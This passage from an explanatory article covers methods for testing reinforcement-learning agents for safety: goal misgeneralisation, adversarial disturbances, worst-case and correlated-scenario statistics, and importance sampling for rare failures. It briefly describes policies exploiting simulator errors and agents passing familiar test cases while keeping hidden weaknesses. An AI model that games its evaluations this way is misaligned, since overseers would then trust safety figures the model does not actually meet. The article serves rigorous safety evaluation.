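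Lucky successes can make the problem harder to see because they can look like partial understanding. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that its trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins that it didn't happen to touch. The paper suggests that it did slightly better than the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

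The length of the test can't make up for a narrow distribution. Suppose this agent passes every level with the coin at the end and 59 per cent of the others:

| Share of test levels with the coin elsewhere | Chance of passing 299 levels in a row |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 10% | about 1 in 260,000 |

The agent would pass even a million levels if the coin were never moved. A test that checked only safety would not detect the problem even if the coin were moved in every level, because running past a coin harms nobody.

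### How to expose a wrong goal

A tester can check whether an agent has learned the wrong goal by separating features that always occurred together in training. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a T-shaped maze where the reward was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The agent found the reward about 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose the reward's side independently of the floor, its success rate fell to about 50 per cent, because it had been using the floor to choose a side. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward side, still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

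Another of their examples shows why a tester should report results for separate parts of the distribution. They trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. On test scenarios with the same restriction, it succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time. They then moved the reward:

| Position of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| South | 99% |
| West | 71% |
| East | 51% |
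| North | 23% |

Averaging over the four positions would give 61 per cent, which is enough to tell that something is wrong but not where. Déletang and colleagues recommend dividing the scenarios into groups, estimating the success rate in each, and then subdividing the groups with low rates.

This only works if somebody thinks of the right feature to vary. A tester who hasn't noticed that the floor predicts the reward has no reason to change the floor. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the misleading feature can be much harder than discovering that the agent isn't following the reward.

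More varied training makes a wrong goal less likely, but the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested three maze games in which a mouse could learn a wrong goal. With ordinary randomised training, the mouse reliably learned the right goal only when the right and wrong goals conflicted in about 1 per cent of the training levels in one game, and in about 10 per cent in the other two.

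They also prove that rare conflicts may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a share α of training levels. An agent that follows the wrong goal loses at most α in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training may end with an agent that follows the wrong goal.

### Random noise and deliberate opponents

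*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The tester can apply the disturbance at every step, at intervals or once per episode, either during training or only during testing.

Random disturbances are drawn from a fixed normal or uniform distribution, regardless of how the agent is doing. In adversarial tests, an opponent chooses disturbances to make the agent do badly, within limits that the tester sets. The suite can also change the robot's body, for example by lengthening its torso, or its surroundings, for example by adding wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

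In one experiment, a language model acted as the opponent by feeding false observations to a simulated four-legged robot. The model received a description of the task and the current state and reward. Its disturbances reduced the robot's reward more than uniform random noise limited to the same range. Gu and colleagues also found that random noise hurt a simulated running robot more when the robot had trained without noise.

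These experiments measure reward, but the distinction between random and adversarial disturbances also applies to a pass/fail test. A run without failures bounds the failure rate only for the random noise or opponent used in the test, so a cleverer opponent might still defeat the agent. The CORE-RL results showed that a disturbance labelled "adversarial" can be easier for an agent to handle than random sensor noise, so the tester should state who or what chose the disturbances and how large they could be.

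### Average case or worst case?

The tests in the earlier sections bound the average failure rate over a distribution. A buyer may instead want the agent to be safe in the worst conditions it could meet. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for six simulated robots, defines worst-case performance as the lowest expected reward over a stated range of physical settings. Training on randomly chosen settings raises the average reward over that range but does not directly improve the worst case. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method with good average rewards but an extreme drop in the worst case.

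The worst case depends on how wide a range the tester chooses. In RRLS, the torso mass of a simulated humanoid can vary from 0.1 to 16, a 160-fold change that few real robots will undergo. RRLS and Robust Gymnasium are both still new and not widely used, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), so testers can't yet rely on them for a generally accepted range.

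Researchers often estimate the worst case by running the agent at every point on a grid of settings, as in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). A pass/fail test can also use a grid. Suppose a buyer wants a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at each of nine settings. The tester runs 299 scenarios at each setting and accepts the agent only if it passes all 2,691. This test needs no Bonferroni correction, because an agent that fails more than 1 per cent of the time at any one setting has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 scenarios there. CORE-RL needed the correction because it reported a separate bound for each setting.

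The zero-failure version of this test rejects most good agents. An agent that fails 0.1 per cent of the time at every setting would pass all nine tests only 7 per cent of the time. If the tester runs 1,049 scenarios at each setting and allows up to five failures in each test, that agent would pass all nine 99 per cent of the time, but the tests would take 9,441 scenarios in total. Ten values for each of three physical quantities would make 1,000 settings, and even the zero-failure version would then take 299,000 scenarios. Passing at every grid point also doesn't guarantee that the agent would pass at the settings in between, so testers may prefer to search for hard scenarios directly.

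Some scenarios are impossible, such as a floor where hazards completely surround the goal. Every agent fails these, so a worst-case score that includes them doesn't separate good agents from bad ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this by measuring regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a scenario and the reward the agent received. They prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret close enough to the minimum, the agent must pursue the right goal on any distribution of the scenarios considered.

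Their practical methods only approximate this. In one maze game, they worked when the goals conflicted in 1 per cent of training levels, whereas ordinary training needed conflicts in about 10 per cent. In the most complex game, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable reward was inaccurate.

Before a pass/fail test, the tester can remove impossible scenarios using a rule that doesn't depend on how the agent being tested performs. Cornelisse and colleagues could assume their scenes were possible because a human driver had reached each endpoint in the original recording.

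### Tying a claim to stated conditions

Since a pass applies only to the conditions tested, a safety claim should state them. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt an engineering method for analysing hazards to learned policies. They divide a mission into phases, list the ways in which the agent's actions could cause harm in each, and test the agent under increasingly difficult conditions. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to fly past a tree:

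| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions that closely match its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that don't vary in size. An operator can check this simple operational design domain by measuring the wind before take-off.

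The claim has a useful form, but the evidence for it is weak. The windless result comes from 20 flights, all successful, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate. If the 4.5 m/s result also comes from 20 flights, with one failure, the bound is 22 per cent. In some of the windless flights, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, but these flights still counted as successes. They would have failed if a pass required both safety and task completion.

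A stronger test would require 299 clean flights within the stated conditions, but the tester would still have to decide how often to use each wind speed. If the tester draws wind speeds uniformly from 0 to 4.5 m/s, a drone that fails 10 per cent of flights in the top tenth of that range, and none elsewhere, has an average failure rate of 1 per cent. On a windy coast where nearly all flights fall in that top tenth, the drone will fail nearly ten times as often as a buyer would expect from the certificate. The tester can avoid this by running a separate test at the highest wind speeds in the range.

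### From the simulator to the real world

Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that their simulator is accurate, and warn that real flights may reveal failures it can't reproduce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap as the resulting difference in a policy's results. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy copes well with the differences. For example, drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions in real races.

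Their survey lists many things that simulators simplify or omit. A real battery's voltage drops under heavy load, so the motors may produce less force than the policy expects. Objects deform and slip in ways that simple contact models miss, and joints wear out. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions. Simulators often ignore real disturbances or replace them with bell-curve noise, which misses how one disturbance can be linked to the next, as when a slippery patch of floor affects several steps in a row.

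Training can make the problem worse, because a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A robot might learn a grip that works only because the simulator miscalculates friction. It would then pass any number of simulated scenarios but fail in reality.

Running more simulated scenarios gives a tighter bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but does not reduce the reality gap. To bound the real failure rate from simulated results, the tester would need a defensible limit on how much worse the agent could do in reality. Without that limit, simulation can still reject bad agents before any real trials, but the bound on the real failure rate has to come from real trials. Fifty real trials without a failure bound that rate at 5.8 per cent, whether the agent first passed 1,000 simulated scenarios or ten million.

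## What if the scenarios are not independent?

Fifty clean trials bound the failure rate at 5.8 per cent only if they are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of passing another. The zero-failure formula uses the same factor, 1 − p, for every scenario. Each factor after the first should be the chance of passing that scenario given that the agent passed all the earlier ones. If earlier passes make later ones more likely, these factors are larger than 1 − p, and a bad agent is more likely to have a clean run than the formula gives.

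Suppose the floor robot always fails on 5 per cent of layouts and never on the rest. If the tester draws a new layout for each of 299 scenarios, the robot has about one chance in 4.6 million of passing them all. If the tester instead draws 13 layouts and runs the robot 23 times on each, the total is still 299 scenarios, but the robot has a 51 per cent chance of passing them all, because the result depends only on whether any of the 13 layouts is a bad one.

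### How scenarios become linked

Testers can repeat layouts by accident. A simulator generates its random choices from a number called a seed, so 20 copies running in parallel with the same seed may all produce the same floors. Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the problem. Kaur points out that test prompts for language models often come from a modest number of templates, and that a model's answers to prompts from the same template tend to agree. Making 1,000 floors by slightly moving the hazards on 50 originals creates the same problem. Independently drawn floors that happen to look alike do not cause this problem.

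Scenarios are also linked when something carries over from one to the next. If a robot knocks a box into the aisle, the box may make its next scenario harder, and an agent with memory may use the same wrong map in several scenarios. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous operation.

Software failures can cluster even when scenarios don't share a layout. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The inputs that trigger a fault may lie close together, so a system that drifts into that region can stay there for a while. A first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make a second more likely. A self-driving car may make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions.

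### A thousand passes on fifty layouts

Suppose the floor robot passes 1,000 scenarios, but the tester used only 50 layouts and ran the robot 20 times on each. If the scenarios were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on ρ, the correlation between results on the same layout. ρ is 0 if the layout makes no difference to the result and 1 if the layout alone decides it.

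Statisticians use ρ to calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent scenarios that would measure the failure rate equally precisely. With *m* runs on each layout,

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149.

| Correlation within a layout | Effective sample | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
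| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

More runs on the same 50 layouts would hardly help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a limit of 1/ρ on the effective sample from a single group of correlated judgements, however many judgements are added. With ρ = 0.3, one layout therefore counts as at most 3.3 independent scenarios, and 50 layouts count as at most 167. To reach an effective sample of 299 with 20 runs per layout, the tester would need 101 layouts and 2,020 runs, whereas 299 runs would be enough if each used a different layout.

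Kaur cautions that the effective sample size is only a rough guide when there are no failures, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each layout's failure probability is drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.3, that model gives the robot a bound of 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent from the effective sample size. But the bound depends on how failures are spread over the layouts. If the robot never fails on most layouts and fails 31 per cent of its runs on a few bad ones, ρ is again about 0.3, but the bound is 1.8 per cent. No other pattern with the same correlation gives a higher bound, so the rough figure of 2.0 per cent is slightly higher than necessary here.

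Whether the tester needs a correction depends on where the layouts came from. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the usual correction assumes the population contains groups that the sample missed. That is true if the tester drew the 50 layouts from thousands of possible ones. But all 1,000 passes count, and the bound of 0.3 per cent holds, if the 50 layouts are the buyer's only warehouses, the robot will use them all equally, and chance events in one run don't affect another.

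### Why a clean record cannot reveal the correlation

When an agent has failed a few times, the tester can check whether the failures occurred on the same layouts. Kaur gives an example in which Anthropic tested its language model Claude 2 by sampling five answers to each of 328 prompts. Only four prompts produced an answer that counted as harmful, but one of those four disrupted the model in about half of its answers, so answers to the same prompt were clearly correlated.

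After 1,000 passes and no failures, the tester can't estimate from the results how correlated the scenarios are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction for clustered questions, which multiplies the distances from the average for every pair of results in the same cluster. If the agent passes every scenario, every distance is zero, so the calculated margin of error is zero whatever the true correlation. *Physical AI* recommends bootstrapping by task, run or site, which means redrawing whole groups of recorded results at random to see how much the average varies. That doesn't help either, because every redrawn result is a pass and the average never changes.

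The tester therefore has to estimate the correlation from similar agents that did fail, design the test so that scenarios cannot affect one another, or make an assumption and state it.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to include such an assumption in the calculation. The tester specifies a few probabilities rather than a complete prior, which many testers can't justify. The result is the lowest confidence in the target given by any prior consistent with those probabilities.

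The tester must state four things, shown here with example values for a robot that has to meet a 1 per cent target:

| What the tester states | Example |
|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability considered possible | 0 |
| Confidence that the agent meets a stricter engineering goal | 80% that p is at most 0.1% |
| Belief that a failure makes another failure less likely next time | 0% |
| Belief that a failure makes another failure more likely next time | 5% |

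The remaining 95 per cent is the tester's belief in independence. To model dependence, Salako and Zhao use λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then

(1 − p) × (1 − p(1 − λ)/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

If λ = p, the scenarios are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ = 1, the agent either passes every scenario in the test or fails every one, so its chance of a clean run is 1 − p however long the test is.

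The lowest confidence comes from a prior that puts the whole 5 per cent on an agent with λ = 1 and a failure probability just above the target. That agent has a 99 per cent chance of passing any number of scenarios, so a longer test does almost nothing to rule it out. The method gives these results for the example:

| Passes without a failure | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 5% doubt |
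|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 87% |
| 299 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 45% |

With 5 per cent doubt that the scenarios are independent, confidence never reaches 95 per cent, and it starts to fall after about 330 passes. This is because an agent that fails 0.1 per cent of the time becomes less likely to pass every scenario as their number grows, while a bad agent whose results are perfectly correlated remains just as likely to pass them all.

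Salako and Zhao's own figures are more extreme. After 100,000 passes, with an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000, the 99 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0047 per cent if the tester is certain of independence. If the tester instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35 per cent to positive correlation, the bound rises to 10 per cent, more than 2,000 times as high.

Confidence doesn't fall if the system might have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider that plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a self-driving car. Even then, a tester who is 70 per cent sure that the system has no faults, and has 5 per cent doubt about independence, can never be more than 93 per cent confident.

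A few failures can help in the long run, because a mix of passes and failures rules out perfectly correlated results. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after far more testing. However, if the tester believes in positive correlation at least as strongly as they believe that the agent meets the engineering goal, a few isolated failures leave the lowest confidence at zero, no matter how many passes follow.

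### Should testers rely on these beliefs?

The main objection is that the result depends on a number nobody can measure. Few testers could say whether their doubt is 0.1 or 0.35 per cent, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, acknowledges that turning expert judgement into a prior is an open problem. The worst case, in which one failure guarantees another, is also extreme, and a tester who fully resets the simulator between scenarios has good reason to reject it. Finally, the model links each scenario only to the one before it, so it poorly describes a longer series with 20 runs on one layout scattered through it.

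A method called "conservative" does not always give a cautious answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this conservatism "relative, not absolute", since it depends on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they cite Popov's comparison of two ways to assess a self-driving car. The conservative method, which ignored the car's different operating modes, was sometimes more optimistic than a Bayesian method that included them.

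A tester who uses the zero-failure formula also relies on a belief, namely that the chance of any correlation is exactly zero. That is harder to defend than 1 or 2 per cent. The conservative method is most useful for finding out how much doubt about independence a claim can withstand. In the example above, the tester can reach 95 per cent confidence only if that doubt is at most about 2.5 per cent. A tester who can't defend that figure should improve the design of the test, because running more scenarios will not solve the problem.

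### Robots that work without a reset

In a factory, each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) presents seven simulated industrial tasks that work this way, including loading a conveyor, filling a rack and tending a press. A container that the robot leaves crooked in the rack stays there and may block the next container.

If jobs were independent, a robot that completes 95 per cent of single jobs would complete 20 in a row 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it would do so 82 per cent of the time. When jobs share a scene, the true figures could be higher or lower. Holiday Robotics advises testers to treat the whole run as the unit of statistical analysis, because counting jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. It adds that standard corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are only a few runs.

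The benchmark also allows a pass rule for whole runs, under which the robot must complete a set number of jobs with no failures, timeouts, stalls or safety violations. The zero-failure formula still applies, with each run counted as one scenario. Fifty-nine clean runs of 20 jobs each show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 5 per cent of runs contain a failure. Treating the same record as 1,180 independent jobs would give an upper bound of 0.25 per cent on the failure rate per job, which the evidence may not support. One continuous run of 1,180 clean jobs would be a single observation, so at the same confidence level, up to 95 per cent of such runs could contain a failure.

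Holiday Robotics has checked the scoring rules with scripted movements but has not yet compared policies on the benchmark. Nobody yet knows how much results vary between runs, or how many runs are needed to detect a difference in performance between two robots.

### Designing a test with independent scenarios

A full reset restores the simulator and the agent's memory to their starting state, then draws a new scenario with a new seed. Physical tests also need a reset before each attempt. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, treats each real attempt as independent, and an operator resets and randomises the scene before each one. Attempts that all share one room, camera and operator may still be dependent, so it helps to spread them over several sites and days.

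Resetting can also hide a problem the buyer needs to know about. If a factory robot gets a tidy scene before every test job, the test doesn't show how it copes with its own mess. The tester should instead reset only between runs, and make each run as long as the robot will have to work between resets in the factory.

If a simulator can easily generate new layouts, the tester should run the agent on each one only once. A second run on the same layout never provides more evidence about the average failure rate than a run on a new one, and usually provides less.

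If new layouts are expensive, the tester can run the agent several times on each layout but count each layout as one result, which is a pass only if the agent passes every run. The 1,000 clean scenarios then become 50 clean layouts. With 95 per cent confidence, the robot would fail at least once in 20 runs on at most 5.8 per cent of layouts, and its failure rate per scenario can't be higher than that. This bound requires no assumption about ρ, but the 50 layouts must be independent draws. The tester should also report the number of layouts and the runs on each, so that a buyer with evidence of a lower correlation can calculate a tighter bound.

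## What can be done when failures are too rare to meet by chance?

If an agent fails once in 100,000 scenarios, a tester who runs it on 10,000 random scenarios has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A longer random test would solve this, but some failures are so rare that nobody could run one long enough. The tester then has to search for failures deliberately, and the formulas for random scenarios no longer apply to the results.

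### How long would a random test take?

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

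A real fleet would probably have some fatal crashes. To measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to wait for 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Testing the injury rate is more realistic. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

Engineers faced the same problem earlier with aircraft computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so one test unit would take 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and 10,000 units would take 114 years.

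Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing by much, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the program kept improving at that rate, it would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini give a less extreme example from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

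Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They thought this exception would seldom help with real-time software, but an agent in a fast simulator comes closer to meeting it. At 100 episodes a second, a simulator runs 300,000 scenarios in 50 minutes, and if the agent passes them all, the result supports a failure rate of at most one in 100,000.

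Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation and the program that decides pass or fail can be trusted. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for an earlier reactor. Demonstrating the newer requirement at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

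These calculations credit a system only for its test record. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, points out that nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. But including that confidence makes the result depend heavily on the prior, so the same contributor finds that strong claims remain hard to prove. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours must already believe that the typical time to failure is a million hours in order to believe it after the test. Such prior beliefs are not always well founded. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

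### Finding a failure or estimating the failure rate

A tester may want to find a rare failure, so that the developer can study and fix it, or to estimate how often failures occur. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, treat these as separate tasks, called failure search and risk estimation. They judge a search by how many episodes it takes to find the first failure, and an estimate of *p*, the agent's failure probability, by how many episodes it takes to get reliably close to the true value.

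Suppose the floor robot fails when a hazard lies beside its starting position, and also when a hazard hides the goal from its sensors. A search for failures succeeds even if it exposes only the first weakness, but an estimate of the failure rate that ignores the second is too low. If the tester knew the robot's chance of failing each layout, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the worst layout repeatedly, but this would reveal almost nothing about the failure rate on the rest.

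### Importance sampling

A tester can draw hard scenarios more often than they naturally occur and still estimate *p* correctly, by giving each failure less weight the more the test over-represents its kind of scenario. This is importance sampling. As before, q(s) is the share of scenarios of kind *s* in the scenario distribution, and f(s) is the chance that the agent fails one of them:

p = Σ q(s) × f(s)

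The tester picks a different distribution for the test, r(s), in which hard scenarios are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by r(s) leaves the total unchanged:

p = Σ r(s) × (q(s) / r(s)) × f(s)

The new expression is an average over scenarios drawn from r(s), in which each failure has a weight of q(s)/r(s) instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester draws *n* scenarios from r(s), adds up the weights of the failures and divides by *n*. The estimate equals *p* on average, as long as r(s) is above zero for every kind of scenario the agent can fail.

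Suppose one layout in 1,000 has a hazard beside the start, the robot fails half of those layouts, and it never fails any others. Its true failure probability is 0.05 per cent. The tester makes the dangerous layouts half of the test:

| | Hazard beside the start | Other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the scenario distribution | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |

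In 1,000 test scenarios, the robot fails about 250 times, always on the dangerous layouts. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.05 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points. A random test would need about 666,000 scenarios to be equally precise.

Suppose the robot also fails in one in 10,000 of the other layouts, which raises its true failure probability to 0.06 per cent. About 95 per cent of tests will include no such failure and will give an estimate near 0.05 per cent. In most of the others, one failure with a weight of 1.998 will raise the estimate to about 0.25 per cent. The method is still right on average, but a single test will probably give a figure that is too low.

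Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when r(s) is proportional to q(s) × √f(s). If the agent is 100 times as likely to fail one kind of scenario as another, the tester should increase that kind's share of the test by a factor ten times as large. The square root is there because chance events during an episode can make the agent pass a scenario on one attempt and fail it on the next. If every scenario always had the same result, the ideal test would contain only scenarios that the agent fails.

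To use this rule, a tester draws a scenario from the original distribution, runs it with probability √f(s), and otherwise discards it. Drawing a scenario takes almost no time compared with running the agent on it, but the tester doesn't know f(s).

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict f(s). Such a network normally needs many examples of failure to learn from, but their agents rarely failed. On one task, keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet, the median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000.

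They solved this by training the predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often. The predictor learned from each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training program had added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. The program had already recorded these episodes, so the predictor needed no extra ones.

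In the humanoid task, a scenario is a standing pose, and the agent fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from episodes in which another agent had stayed upright, so that no pose would make staying upright impossible. In the other task, the agent drives a simulated racing car on a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The researchers tested five agents per task.

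For failure search, the program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. For risk estimation, it used importance sampling. The table gives median results for the search, and the number of episodes needed for an estimate that is within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time:

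| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction for the same agent | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure of the humanoid agent. The predictor took 70 minutes to train, and finding a failure with it then took 6 minutes. A tester who ran as many random episodes as the developer had used for training would still have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and most evaluations are far shorter than training.

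The predictor helped much less with risk estimation, where it reduced the number of humanoid episodes 34-fold. An estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. Being within a factor of three of the true rate is also a wide margin. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, any estimate between one in 330,000 and one in 37,000 would count as close enough. To check the estimates, Uesato and colleagues had to measure the true rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

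Another method is to rerun the scenarios that the agent failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, taking a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. But one of the five humanoid agents passed every old scenario and still failed on new ones, so it had learned to handle those particular poses without losing the underlying weakness.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose among versions of an agent. Of 50 versions saved during humanoid training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the tester could not rank those 36. Choosing by the importance-sampling estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The latest version was not a safe default, because reliability rose and fell during training.

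### What if strong agents fail differently?

This method works only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption by splitting the chance of failure into two factors:

chance of failure = difficulty of the scenario × weakness of the agent

A weak agent that fails 100 times as often as the final agent provides 100 times as many examples of which scenarios are difficult. The tester can't tell from those failures exactly how often the final agent will fail, but doesn't need to know that to choose scenarios, because doubling every predicted failure rate would leave the scenarios' ranking and their shares of the test unchanged.

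There is some reason to expect related failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in programs that separate teams write for the same job: some inputs are harder for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Uesato and colleagues add that their estimates would have varied wildly if the predictor had led the tester to neglect an important kind of failure. That is good evidence for two tasks in which the weak and strong agents came from the same training runs, but weaker evidence for an agent trained by a different method.

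Training can also create new weaknesses. Early versions of the floor robot might run into hazards on crowded floors, while the final version has learned to drive fast and sometimes skids into a single hazard on an open floor. A predictor trained on the early versions would rate open floors as safe. A guided search would concentrate on crowded floors and could take longer than a random search to find a failure. Importance sampling would include few open floors, so most estimates would be too low, as in the example of the unexpected failures. If the predictor gave open floors a failure probability of exactly zero, the test would never include them, and running more scenarios would not correct the estimate.

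Uesato and colleagues took some precautions in case the predictor is wrong. A predictor that learns from weak agents tends to overestimate the risk, which keeps apparently easy scenarios in the test. They also built the humanoid predictor to give higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar poses. They suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures and the guided test's estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but the tester still relies on the predictor when failures are too rare for the random test to check it.

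### Searching for dangerous situations

A tester without training records can search the environment itself. Tappler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program first searches for any sequence of moves that completes the level. When Mario dies, it returns to an earlier point and tries a different move. If the outcome of a move depends on chance, the program repeats the move enough times that rare outcomes are likely to appear. The zero-failure formula gives the number of repetitions. For example, an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent requires 22 repetitions to have a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

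The places where the program had to turn back are useful for testing because a wrong move there can make death unavoidable. The tester replays the successful moves up to one of these places, then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. If Mario dies, the agent fails the test. Tappler and colleagues repeated each test ten times. They also started some tests slightly earlier or later, which exposed failures that had not appeared from the original starting points.

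The least safe of the three main agents failed about 38 per cent of the basic tests, and the safest failed 10 per cent. The program put the agents in dangerous positions that they might rarely reach by themselves, and the method does not measure how often they would, so these figures are not failure rates for normal play.

Fuzzing, another technique from software testing, starts with a pool of ordinary scenarios. A typical program picks one, alters some of its details and runs the agent on it. The program adds the altered scenario to the pool if the result looks promising, for example because the agent earned little reward, came close to a crash or reached a situation that earlier tests had not covered. Over many rounds, the pool fills with scenarios that are harder or stranger than the originals.

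Tappler and colleagues tested performance with a version modelled on evolution. They began with the successful sequence of moves and produced 50 generations of 50 sequences each. The program made new sequences by inserting, removing or changing moves, or by joining the start of one sequence to the end of another. It was more likely to build on sequences that earned more reward or reached new parts of the level. The agent then had to continue from a varied set of positions taken from the best sequence in each generation. This took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

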